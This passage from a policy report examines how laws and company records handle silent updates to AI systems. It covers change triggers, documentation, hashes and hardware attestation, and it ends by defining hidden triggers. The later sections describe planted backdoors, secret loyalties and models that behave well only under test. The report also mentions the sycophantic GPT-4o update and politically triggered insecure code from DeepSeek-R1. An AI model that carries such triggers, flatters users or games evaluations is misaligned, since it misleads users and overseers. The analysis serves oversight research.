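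Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools and other resources have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the Code's conditions for being "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

It is not always clear how these rules apply to system-layer changes. The chapter covers models rather than systems, although its recitals require risk assessments to account for the surrounding software as far as the company can reasonably foresee it. A new tool clearly can require an update. A company that removes a filter its risk assessment relied on has probably undermined its justification too. But the duty to finish the work before release applies to "a deliberate change to a model", and a company could argue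 that a filter is not part of the model. It would then have a reasonable time to finish the work rather than a firm deadline.

Measure 7.6 also depends on what the company understands about its own change. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update, released before the Code, was a deliberate change that looked good in standard tests but turned out to be sycophantic. A signatory in the same position might have no reasonable grounds to update its report until after the release. Even then, it would have to decide whether flattery affected any of the systemic risks in the report.

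Companies often test a new version on some users before general release. CERRE notes that the AI Act exempts testing before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests, with a plan, registration and informed consent, but general-purpose models have no equivalent. It is therefore unclear whether sending a random tenth of users to an updated model counts as development or release, and whether the new Model Report has to come first.

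### Substantially modified models in California

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Anyone can read this report, whereas the EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The model in the calculation above, at 5 × 10²⁵, would reach only half that threshold, although the EU would presume that it has systemic risk.

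SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they determine when a modification is large enough to require a report. They must also follow those frameworks, so the Attorney General could take action against a company that ignored its own criterion. Challenging a company that had chosen a very lax criterion would be harder. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, and the law gives them no other guidance on what "substantially modified" means.

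### Medical devices and China's algorithm filings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require makers of medical software to get its approval before they change the software. A device maker generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. This suits a device that rarely changes, but it would be slow and expensive for a program that its maker retrains every few months.

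Congress therefore passed a law in December 2022 that allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Later changes that follow the plan need no further submission. Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier version of this approach, in which the FDA paired a list of expected changes with an "algorithm change protocol" and monitoring of real-world performance.

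Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software for new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version finds only 93%, the company cannot release it under the plan. The FDA reviews the plan before the company can use it. The EU's exemption for planned changes is close to this, but most providers of the systems listed in Annex III would approve their own plans.

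China's trigger is simpler. A provider must amend its filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of a change to the filed information. The 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation require this filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public, and rules issued in 2023 extended the duty to generative AI services of this kind. The provider must first file within ten working days of starting the service, giving details that include the type of algorithm, its field of application and a self-assessment report.

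The Chinese provider only has to compare the new system with what it filed, which is easier to check than whether a change is material and leaves less room for argument. But the duty depends on how detailed the filing was. A provider that filed only a general description of its algorithm could retrain the model repeatedly without making the filing inaccurate. The amendment also comes after the change, so it gives the authorities a more accurate record but doesn't delay a risky release.

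### Five changes compared

The table shows how these rules apply to five changes, assuming that each regime covers the system in question and that the company had not planned the change in advance, except where the table mentions a plan. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, not rulings by an authority.

| Rule | One-line edit to the system prompt | New safety filter | Lower numerical precision | Small fine-tune (0.1% of original computation) | Silent switch to another model |
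|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if it affects compliance or changes the purpose | New assessment if it affects compliance, for example by wrongly rejecting one group's applications | New assessment if the loss of accuracy affects compliance | New assessment if it affects compliance | New assessment very likely |
| One-third rule, when a downstream company makes the change | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty on the compute test | No duty, since nobody has modified a model |
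| Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | Update only if it undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Unlikely if it only adds protection | Unlikely, unless it weakens safeguards | Update before release if it undermines that case | A new model needs its own report; one with a report may need nothing |
| California SB 53 | Probably no report | Probably no report | Unclear | Depends on the developer's own criterion | Report only if the other model is new or substantially modified |
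| FDA, medical devices | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Same test as for a prompt edit | Same test as for a prompt edit | None if an approved plan covers it; otherwise the same test | New submission very likely |
| China's algorithm filing | Probably no amendment | Amendment if the filing describes the filters | Probably no amendment | Amendment only if it alters filed information | Amendment if the filing identifies the model |

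Switching users to a different model without telling them may affect the answers they get more than any of the other changes, but the rules for frontier models may require nothing new if both models already have reports. For example, a company could move its free users from an expensive model to a cheaper one that it released last year. Each model's report would still be accurate, but the users would not know which report now applied to them.

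The tests have a similar weakness with the prompt edit. One line can tell a chatbot to avoid a political subject or recommend a sponsor's products, as the edit to Grok's prompt showed. If the chatbot has no high-risk purpose and the edit does not affect catastrophic or systemic risk, none of the EU or Californian tests in the table would clearly apply. Other laws, such as consumer protection law, might still prohibit the result.

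### How many changes to disclose

Ferrario and Hatherley warn that requiring companies to announce every change would soon overload users. They give an example of a change that does need announcing. A program helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. A hospital network upgrades its scanners, and the provider retrains the program on newer scans. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the program now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients. The retraining is within the limits of the conformity assessment, so the AI Act requires no new one, even though the doctors have learned to rely on the old behaviour.

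Ferrario and Hatherley would have the provider disclose a change when the system has moved far enough from how it behaved when it was first deployed. The provider measures several features of the system, adds up the differences from the original values and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the stroke program has these measurements:

| | Accuracy | False alarms | Patients over 75 recommended for transfer |
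|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After the first update | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| After the second update | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The first update's distance from the original is 0 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04, and the second's is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.09. With a threshold of 0.08, the provider would have to tell users about the second update. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short notice in the program that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and a fuller record for auditors.

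A provider that compared each version with the one before, rather than with the original, would never reach the threshold, because the second update differs from the first by only 0.05. The AI Act's test has a similar gap, since small changes could add up to a substantial modification even though none of them is one on its own. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking the combined effect, but warns that this would add to compliance costs. A practical drawback of the distance rule is that once a system has passed the threshold, every later update will set off a notice unless someone resets the starting point.

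The result also depends on what the provider measures. If it had recorded only accuracy and false alarms, the second update's distance would have been 0.02, and nobody would have told the doctors. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no single correct choice of measures or threshold, and want providers to document the reasons for their choices. The provider would still have a good deal of discretion, but it would have to make these choices in advance and in writing, and an auditor could later examine them.

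During the drafting of the Code of Practice, industry commenters also opposed having to report to regulators every six months on whether companies were following their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. They argued that the requirement was not based on risk and would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. They preferred to provide updates after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final Code requires companies to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, but it kept a six-month interval for reports on the most capable models, with the exceptions described above.

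The objection has some force, since a report that repeats its predecessor takes time to write and gives the AI Office very little information. But "major shifts" has the same weakness as "material" and "substantial", because the company is the first to decide whether the term applies. The company also has a reason to decide that it doesn't, since reporting a change can mean delay and expense. An outsider who disagrees would usually need evidence that only the company holds. If reports are due at fixed intervals, a missing one is easy to notice.

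### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. A capability trigger would apply when a system's score on a set of benchmarks moved past a threshold, when it refused a noticeably different share of a fixed set of dangerous requests, or when it gained a new dangerous capability. The provider would then have to fully re-evaluate the system. A drift trigger would apply when the system's answers to a large set of prompts differed too much from its earlier answers, and the provider would have to update its documentation. A component trigger would apply whenever the provider changed a part such as the system prompt, a filter, a retrieval system or the routing, and the provider would have to log the change within a fixed period, whatever its effect. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrative.

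Under this scheme, the prompt edit, the new filter and the silent switch in the table above would all go into the log. The fine-tune and the lower precision change the model itself, so they would count only if the measurements detected them. The scheme is therefore weak on lower precision, because model equality testing often missed a modest reduction.

The main objection to fixed thresholds is that providers would optimise for the test set. If a provider knows which 500 dangerous requests the regulator uses, it can train its model to keep refusing those while becoming more permissive about everything else. The measured refusal rate would stay the same, so no trigger would apply. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge the problem and suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or letting qualified outsiders test with prompts that the provider hasn't seen. They expect these measures to reduce the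 problem but not remove it.

The component trigger avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on a test score. It does rely on the provider to log changes honestly, and it would produce by far the most notices. To avoid overloading users, a provider could log every edit to a prompt in a file that researchers and regulators can search, and alert users only when an edit affects their work. Ferrario and Hatherley worry mainly about doctors and other users with little time, and they too want auditors to have detailed records. Overload is therefore a strong argument against notifying everyone of every change, but a much weaker one against keeping a complete public log. Companies would also object that such a log could expose trade secrets or details that help people evade a filter.

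Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist clear triggers, which would cost them money, expose them to audits and reduce their freedom to make changes quietly. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The comparison shows that such rules can work in technical industries, but the maker of a medical device such as a stroke detector can test every new version against its one intended use. People use a general chatbot for thousands of purposes, so a regulator would first have to choose which of its behaviours to measure, and the proposal leaves that choice open.

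## Model documentation and change logs: what must be recorded and whether it matches the system served

A company may have to record a change even when it is too small to require a new assessment. The record helps an outsider only if she can obtain it and tell which system it describes. EU law specifies in some detail who may read which record, but it mostly leaves companies to decide how, or whether, to link a record to the system they are serving.

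### Documentation for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, unless the model is open source and has no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out the details for signatories and includes a Model Documentation Form. Signatories can fill in the form or keep the same information in their own format. The form covers the model's name and public versions, release dates, architecture, size, intended uses, training process, data and energy consumption. A company that has modified someone else's model must also name the original and its version.

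Downstream providers, which build the model into their own AI systems, should receive their part of the form without having to ask. They learn the model's approximate size, for example between 50 and 100 billion parameters, but not how the company trained it. They can also ask for further information they need to understand the model or comply with the AI Act, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. The AI Office receives information from the form only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the office strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

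Under Measure 1.1, signatories must update the documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model. They must keep the earlier editions for ten years after the model went on the market. An investigator in 2033 should therefore be able to compare what a company wrote about its model before and after an update in 2026.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the quality and integrity of these records and to protect them from "unintended alterations". That phrase clearly covers a corrupted file or a careless edit. It may not cover a manager who deliberately rewrites an old entry after an accident, although he would be breaching the duty to keep earlier versions. The European Commission encourages signatories to follow established technical standards but doesn't require a specific one.

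The form mainly describes the model itself and how the company distributes it. It has no field for the system prompt, filters or routing, so a company could change all three and every entry might still be accurate.

### Versions and the system prompt in the Model Report

The Model Report, which is required only for models with systemic risk, covers more of the deployed system. Measure 7.1 in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* requires a description of the versions on the market or in use, including how their risks and safeguards differ. The signatory must also provide the system prompt and explain how it intends the model to behave, which topics the model should refuse and how the model should rank conflicting instructions.

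According to the chapter's glossary, versions of one model can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, so a model with a new safety filter is arguably a new version that belongs in the report. This weakens any argument that a company need not update its report before release because a filter is not part of the model.

Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but a company may well use different prompts for its chatbot, programming assistant and voice product, and its business customers write their own. The Model Report also contains the prompt only as of the company's last update to the report. If xAI had filed a Model Report in early May 2025, the AI Office would have had Grok's normal prompt but no record of the edit made on 14 May.

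Each updated report must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the signatory updated the report. The changelog tracks changes to the report rather than the system, so a company that edited its prompt four times between two reports could comply with a single entry.

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems and how the software components feed into each other, as far as they know. This description would naturally cover filters and routing. Signatories must keep it for at least ten years after the model's release, and the AI Office can request it.

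The AI Office receives the Model Report itself without having to request it, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The report includes the results of the relevant safety tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each to help the office judge the quality of the test. But Measure 7.3, which sets out what the report must contain about testing, doesn't require an identifier that would let someone else call the tested version through the API.

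### Change logs and event logs

A change log records changes to a system, and an event log records what the system did. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects an applicant on 12 March. The event log might show that the tool gave her a score of 61 at 14:32, below the cut-off of 65. The change log might show that the vendor had replaced the underlying model on 9 March. An investigator would need both logs to find out whether she would have passed a week earlier. The event log should record which version scored her, because otherwise the investigator can only infer it from the dates.

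The AI Act is stricter about event logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and help the provider and deployer monitor it.

Point 6 on the European Commission's *Annex 4* page requires only a description of the relevant changes the provider has made to the system over its lifecycle. This description is part of the technical documentation, which the provider must prepare before the system goes on the market and then keep up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. An employee can write the description by hand, and the provider decides which changes are relevant. Point 6 doesn't require the date of each change or cover changes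 that the deployer makes. National guidance may fill some of these gaps. For example, the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on tracking changes.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data event logs must contain, so providers must work it out from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. It suggests giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that someone can later reconstruct how the provider produced a model. The Act does set minimum log contents, including the start and end of each use, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from a private company, presents this list as if it applied to every high-risk system.

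Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, as Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers drafting manuals* explains, but deployers need to keep event logs for only six months. If the rejected applicant complains after a year, the vendor should still have its note about replacing the model, but the employer may already have deleted the entry that shows how the tool scored her. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

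### Who can read the records

| Record | Who can read it | How long the company must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation under the Code | Downstream providers, in part; AI Office and national authorities on request | Earlier editions until ten years after the model's release |
| Model Report | AI Office; sometimes the public, as a summary | At least ten years for the supporting documentation |
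| Technical documentation of high-risk systems (not yet in application) | Authorities | Ten years |
| Event logs of high-risk systems (not yet in application) | Whoever controls them, and authorities that can require them | At least six months for deployers |

The public sees very little of this documentation. Signatories must publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request it, and the European Commission encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the content. They must publish a summary of a Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment and safeguards in general terms, but it needn't list the versions or include the system prompt. A model that counts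 as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model needs no public summary.

California's transparency reports are public, but most of what outsiders know about changes to AI systems comes from changelogs and safety reports that companies publish in whatever form they choose.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured the quality of this public information with their Silent Updates Scorecard, which they applied to nine providers. It has 29 questions in seven groups: version identifiers, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, the link between safety evaluations and deployed versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. One rater scored the providers, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence and using archived copies from up to a year earlier where current documents were missing or had changed. A co-author audited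 the evidence but did not score the providers independently, so there is no estimate of how often two raters would disagree.

| Provider | Points | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

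The mean was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum of 37. Cohere and AI21 could score at most 35 because they have no comparable consumer chatbot, so the average of the nine percentages is slightly higher, at 45.0%. Meta may have scored low partly because its API was open only to some developers for parts of the study. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records.

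The total combines quite different matters, such as how many days' notice a provider gives before it retires a model. The answers to individual questions are more informative about whether the records match the systems:

| What the provider does | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
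| Compares the safety of different versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents substantial re-evaluation for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Offers a machine-readable changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, partly |
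| Includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Discloses the exact snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The providers publish a good deal about safety. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro compares that model's refusals with those of the previous model, and xAI corrected an earlier error in its report on Grok 4.1. The scores drop on questions about which exact system the information describes.

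The zero for usage policies is probably the least worrying of the three. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a service, and if it applies to every version, a reader needs only the date to know which policy was in force. The last row, on safety evaluations, matters more because an evaluation describes how a particular system behaves and may be wrong about the next one.

The seven hosts were assessed on whether they disclose four things: the version they serve, technical details such as numerical precision, fixed identifiers for each deployment, and records of past deployments. Six met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The most common omission was numerical precision.

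### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

A chain of custody is a checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the exact system being served. Abraham and Bucknall looked in each provider's latest safety report for a unique identifier for the evaluated version, continued API access to that version, and enough detail about the tests for someone else to repeat them. They also asked whether an outsider could start from an API response, find the evaluation that applies to it and verify the match.

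OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for many categories of dangerous request but does not identify the dated snapshot that produced each score. It attributes the scores to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor could make a reasonable guess, since the date in the snapshot's name matches GPT-5's release. But if she measured a refusal rate three points lower than OpenAI's, she couldn't tell whether she had tested a different snapshot, OpenAI had changed a filter, or her own test differed from the original.

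The API name "deepseek-chat" does not always refer to the same model. When DeepSeek released version 2.5, for example, it kept the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" so that customers' software would go on working, and upgraded both to the new model. A published test of "deepseek-chat" is therefore almost useless without a date. DeepSeek recorded the releases publicly, so a reader who knows the date of a test can look up which model was current. These updates are much less of a problem than silent ones, though the reader still has to trust that DeepSeek's list is complete.

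Anthropic comes closest to linking its evaluations to the model it serves. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed identifier. However, some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some with the safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the model that customers use. As with the other providers, outsiders also can't verify that the API serves the named snapshot.

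A model's version name may guarantee little about the system behind it. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model that reported the same version name on both. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt. On the other, none did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of software may have added it, and the user could not tell which. The result comes from one person's tests, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

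### A review of thirteen companies

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reached the same conclusion about the public documents of seven model developers and six hosts. None of the thirteen met the paper's full criterion for a chain of custody. Their documents did not consistently identify the evaluated version, show through the API which version was running, or explain when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims.

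The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on public documents and there are few large AI companies to include. The second review requires providers to explain when re-evaluation happens. The Scorecard does not have this requirement in quite this form, but a provider that failed the Scorecard's test would also fail this one.

The review's tests of live systems consisted of four small experiments:

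- The first concerned safety responses that redirect the user instead of refusing. For example, a system might answer a question about a dangerous drug dose with general advice on seeking help. A test that counts only refusals would miss a shift towards this kind of answer.
- The second found differences between endpoints that served DeepSeek V3, so a safety result from one endpoint may not hold for another.
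- The third found differences between languages within one deployment. An evaluation in English may therefore say little about the answers a Polish user gets, even if the system never changes.
- The fourth repeated the same requests for 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, and looked for changes over time.

As the language experiment illustrates, even a perfect chain of custody back to the evaluation would tell the Polish user which system was tested, but not whether the tests covered her language. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also at ICML, argues with a proof and experiments that ordinary black-box tests, which examine only a model's visible answers, cannot reliably show whether the model will stay safe after an update. A new version therefore needs its own tests, however well documented the old one was.

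### Content hashes

Several techniques could connect a record to a system more reliably than a name does. The simplest is a content hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. The chance that two given files will match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that match.

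An evaluator can use hashes as part of a chain of custody by hashing the weights she tests and printing the hash in her report. Anyone who later has a copy of the weights can hash it and compare the result with the printed hash. If the two match, the files are identical.

The same method can cover the whole deployed system. For the airline chatbot, the airline and its suppliers could hash the weights, the system prompt, the filter settings and the refund documents separately, list the four strings in a file and hash that file too. A one-word edit to the prompt would change the final string, and comparing the lists would show which part had changed. Retrieval documents that change daily would also change the final string daily, so a busy service might need to keep their hash out of the combined file and record it separately.

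Publishing a hash doesn't reveal the file, which partly answers the objection that change logs expose trade secrets. A company could publish the hash of a confidential prompt and show the prompt only to an auditor, who could confirm that it matches the hash in the log. If the prompt is short, the company should add a long random string before hashing, because otherwise outsiders could test guesses until one matched. Hashes would also help with Measure 1.3. If a company deposited a hash of each edition of its documentation with the AI Office, it could not rewrite an old entry without being caught.

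Replicate already labels its deployments this way, and customers can still look up earlier versions by their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the lack of such links elsewhere is not a technical limitation. Their claim that an evaluator can use the hash to confirm which files Replicate is serving seems slightly too strong. A customer who only uses the API sees the hash that Replicate reports but cannot hash the files on its servers herself. The hash makes it very likely that an accidental mix-up would be noticed, but she still has to trust Replicate to run the files it names.

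### Signed model files

A hash on its own doesn't show who produced a file, so the provider can also sign it. The provider creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It hashes the model file and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. A customer hashes her downloaded copy and uses the public key to check the signature. If someone has altered the file on the way, the check fails.

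A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file was clean when the provider signed it. If an employee tampered with the training data in May and the company signed the finished model in June, every customer's check would still succeed. A thief with the secret key could also produce valid signatures.

Old signatures usually remain valid. A host could keep serving a version that the provider had withdrawn for safety reasons, and it would still pass the signature check. Customers therefore also need a current list of the versions the provider supports.

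### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. For an AI system, it could list the original model, each round of fine-tuning, the datasets, and the software libraries with their versions. In the Code's documentation form, providers record a very small part of such a list, the models from which they built their own.

A bill of materials is mainly useful for tracing problems. If researchers discover that someone has tampered with a public dataset, a hospital with a bill of materials for its diagnostic software can find out the same day whether the software was built with that dataset. Without one, the hospital has to ask the vendor, which may have to ask its own suppliers.

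C2PA sets standards for recording where digital content comes from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a weakness in SPDX, a popular format for listing a system's components. SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker who replaces a component can also replace its hash in the list, and the two will still match. C2PA suggests signing the list to prevent this.

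A signed list proves what its author declared and that nobody has altered the declaration, but not that the declaration is complete. A provider could sign a list that omits a dataset, by mistake or on purpose.

### Hardware attestation

Hashes, signatures and bills of materials all describe files. Hardware attestation provides evidence about what a particular computer is running, and it works roughly as follows:

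1. The maker of a chip builds a secret key into it and vouches for the matching public key with a certificate.
2. When the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the results where later software cannot overwrite them. The software can hash the weights and the system prompt in the same way.
3. A customer's program sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs the stored hashes together with that number. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.
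5. The customer's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those in the safety evaluation.

If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that a genuine chip has loaded the evaluated files. She still has to trust the chip maker and hope nobody has found a way around the chip's protections. She also needs to know that her question went to this server. The chip can ensure this by signing the key that encrypts her connection, so that only the attested server can read the question.

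Attestation would have helped more with some of Anthropic's bugs of summer 2025 than with others. If each connection had been attested and the hashes had covered the server's configuration, a customer could have noticed that Anthropic had sent her request to the wrong kind of server. The compiler bug would have been much harder to catch, because Anthropic would presumably have listed the faulty software as the approved version, and the hashes would have matched even though the answers were wrong.

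Attestation would also create work for providers. A large service may run one model on several kinds of chip and update its software every week, so many combinations of hashes would be valid at once. The provider would have to publish each new combination before customers encountered it. The published list would serve as a detailed change log that customers could check against the running system.

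| Technique | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Two files are identical | Who made the file, and whether the server is running it |
| Signature | A key holder signed this file and nobody has altered it since | Whether the file was clean when signed, and whether it is still current |
| Signed bill of materials | What the author declared about the components | Whether the list is complete and true |
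| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip has loaded files with particular hashes | Whether those files behave safely |

### What the Code asks for

The Code touches on two of these techniques in its security measures. Signatories are to use attested hardware "as appropriate" to protect unreleased weights, and to keep an internal register of every device and location where those weights are stored. The European Commission lists both as protection against unauthorised copying and access. Signatories don't have to give the resulting attestations to customers, although much of the same equipment could be used both to protect weights and to provide customers with attestations.

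The documentation form has a field called "Model authenticity" for evidence of where the model comes from and that it is genuine. For a model that people can download, the European Commission suggests a secure hash, which would be good evidence. For a model offered as a service, it suggests the web address of the endpoint. An address shows where customers send their requests, but not which model processes them, and it can stay the same when the model is updated. Providers are asked for this evidence only "where available", and the form marks it for the AI Office and national authorities but not for downstream providers. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have to ask for the hash separately and explain why it needs it.

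## What a hidden trigger is, and how reliably one can be found

A matching hash can show that a company is serving the file it tested, but not that the tests revealed everything the file can do. Suppose a recruitment tool marks down applicants whose CVs mention a particular trade union but treats everyone else fairly. If no test CV mentions that union, the company could miss the problem even if it keeps accurate records and serves the version it tested.

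### Three conditions

A hidden trigger is an input or circumstance that changes a system's behaviour in a way that is conditional, undisclosed and consequential.

The change is conditional if the behaviour appears, or becomes clearly more likely, when the input or circumstance is present. A chatbot that is rude to everyone has a fault but no trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the simplest version as a rule with two branches:

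answers follow distribution A if the input contains the trigger, and distribution B if it does not

B is the model's normal behaviour and A is usually something harmful. The two distributions can overlap, so that the trigger only makes a bad answer more likely. An outsider then needs a statistical comparison, much like the one for refusal rates, to show that a trigger exists.

The change is undisclosed if nobody has told users and overseers about it. If a company tells a regulator but not its customers, the trigger is hidden only from the customers. Finally, the change is consequential if it affects something people rely on the system for, such as safe code or a fair decision. A trigger that makes a chatbot answer in rhyme when someone wishes it a happy birthday would not be consequential. As with "material" changes, someone has to judge which changes qualify.

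The conditions do not include intent because evidence of what the developer intended is usually inside the company. Outsiders can measure a change in behaviour and search the public documentation for any mention of it.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Kind | What switches the behaviour on | Did anyone intend it? | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Often a fixed word, phrase or date | Yes, whoever tampered with the data, weights or code | Yes, if the behaviour matters |
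| Secret loyalty | Situations in which a favoured person or group could gain | Yes | Yes, but there is no single input to look for |
| Undocumented operator mode | A setting, code or type of account | Yes, perhaps for ordinary reasons | Only if it has serious effects and users or overseers don't know about it |
| Unintended learned bias | A topic or name that the model has come to treat differently | No | Yes, if it matters and nobody has disclosed it |
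| Different behaviour under test | Signs that the model is, or is not, being tested | Possibly | Yes, if the difference matters |

A planted backdoor and a secret loyalty differ mainly in how many situations set them off. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, put them on a spectrum from a fixed trigger to a broad tendency to help a particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use a similar scale that begins with ideological bias, which they consider the least worrying form because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. At the far end is a model that schemes for an attacker in many situations, which they thought was beyond current models but possible in the near future. Their scale covers only deliberate attacks, so it leaves out unintended bias.

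An operator mode can be legitimate. For example, a vendor's technicians might enter a service code that turns off the filters in a hospital's assistant while they look for a fault. The code isn't hidden if the manual mentions it. But if the hospital doesn't know about it, anyone who learned the code could use the assistant without its filters, and the hospital's own tests wouldn't show this.

A model that recognizes tests poses a different problem, because testing it makes it behave well. More tests of the same kind would only produce more good results. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied two experimental backdoors that imitate this situation, in which a system behaves safely before deployment and harmfully afterwards. In one, the trigger was a line of text that gave the current year as 2024.

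### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the hardest published case to classify. CrowdStrike, a US security company, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write code and varied one irrelevant detail in the system prompt, such as who the code was for or where the customer was based. The company ran the open weights directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app or API could not have caused the results.

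With no such detail, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2% when the model was told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, then gave only a one-line refusal.

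CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is about 43%, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. Each setting produced 250 answers, from 50 coding tasks repeated five times. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, and the rise is about 2.2 standard errors. In a single comparison, chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tested 121 settings, so chance alone could produce about six "significant" results at the usual 5% level. The Tibet figure by itself is therefore only modest evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing because the settings with worse code included several subjects one would expect the Chinese government to find sensitive.

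Another language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. That is accurate enough to compare settings if the grader's errors don't depend on the political words, but 85 answers are too few to rule out that they do.

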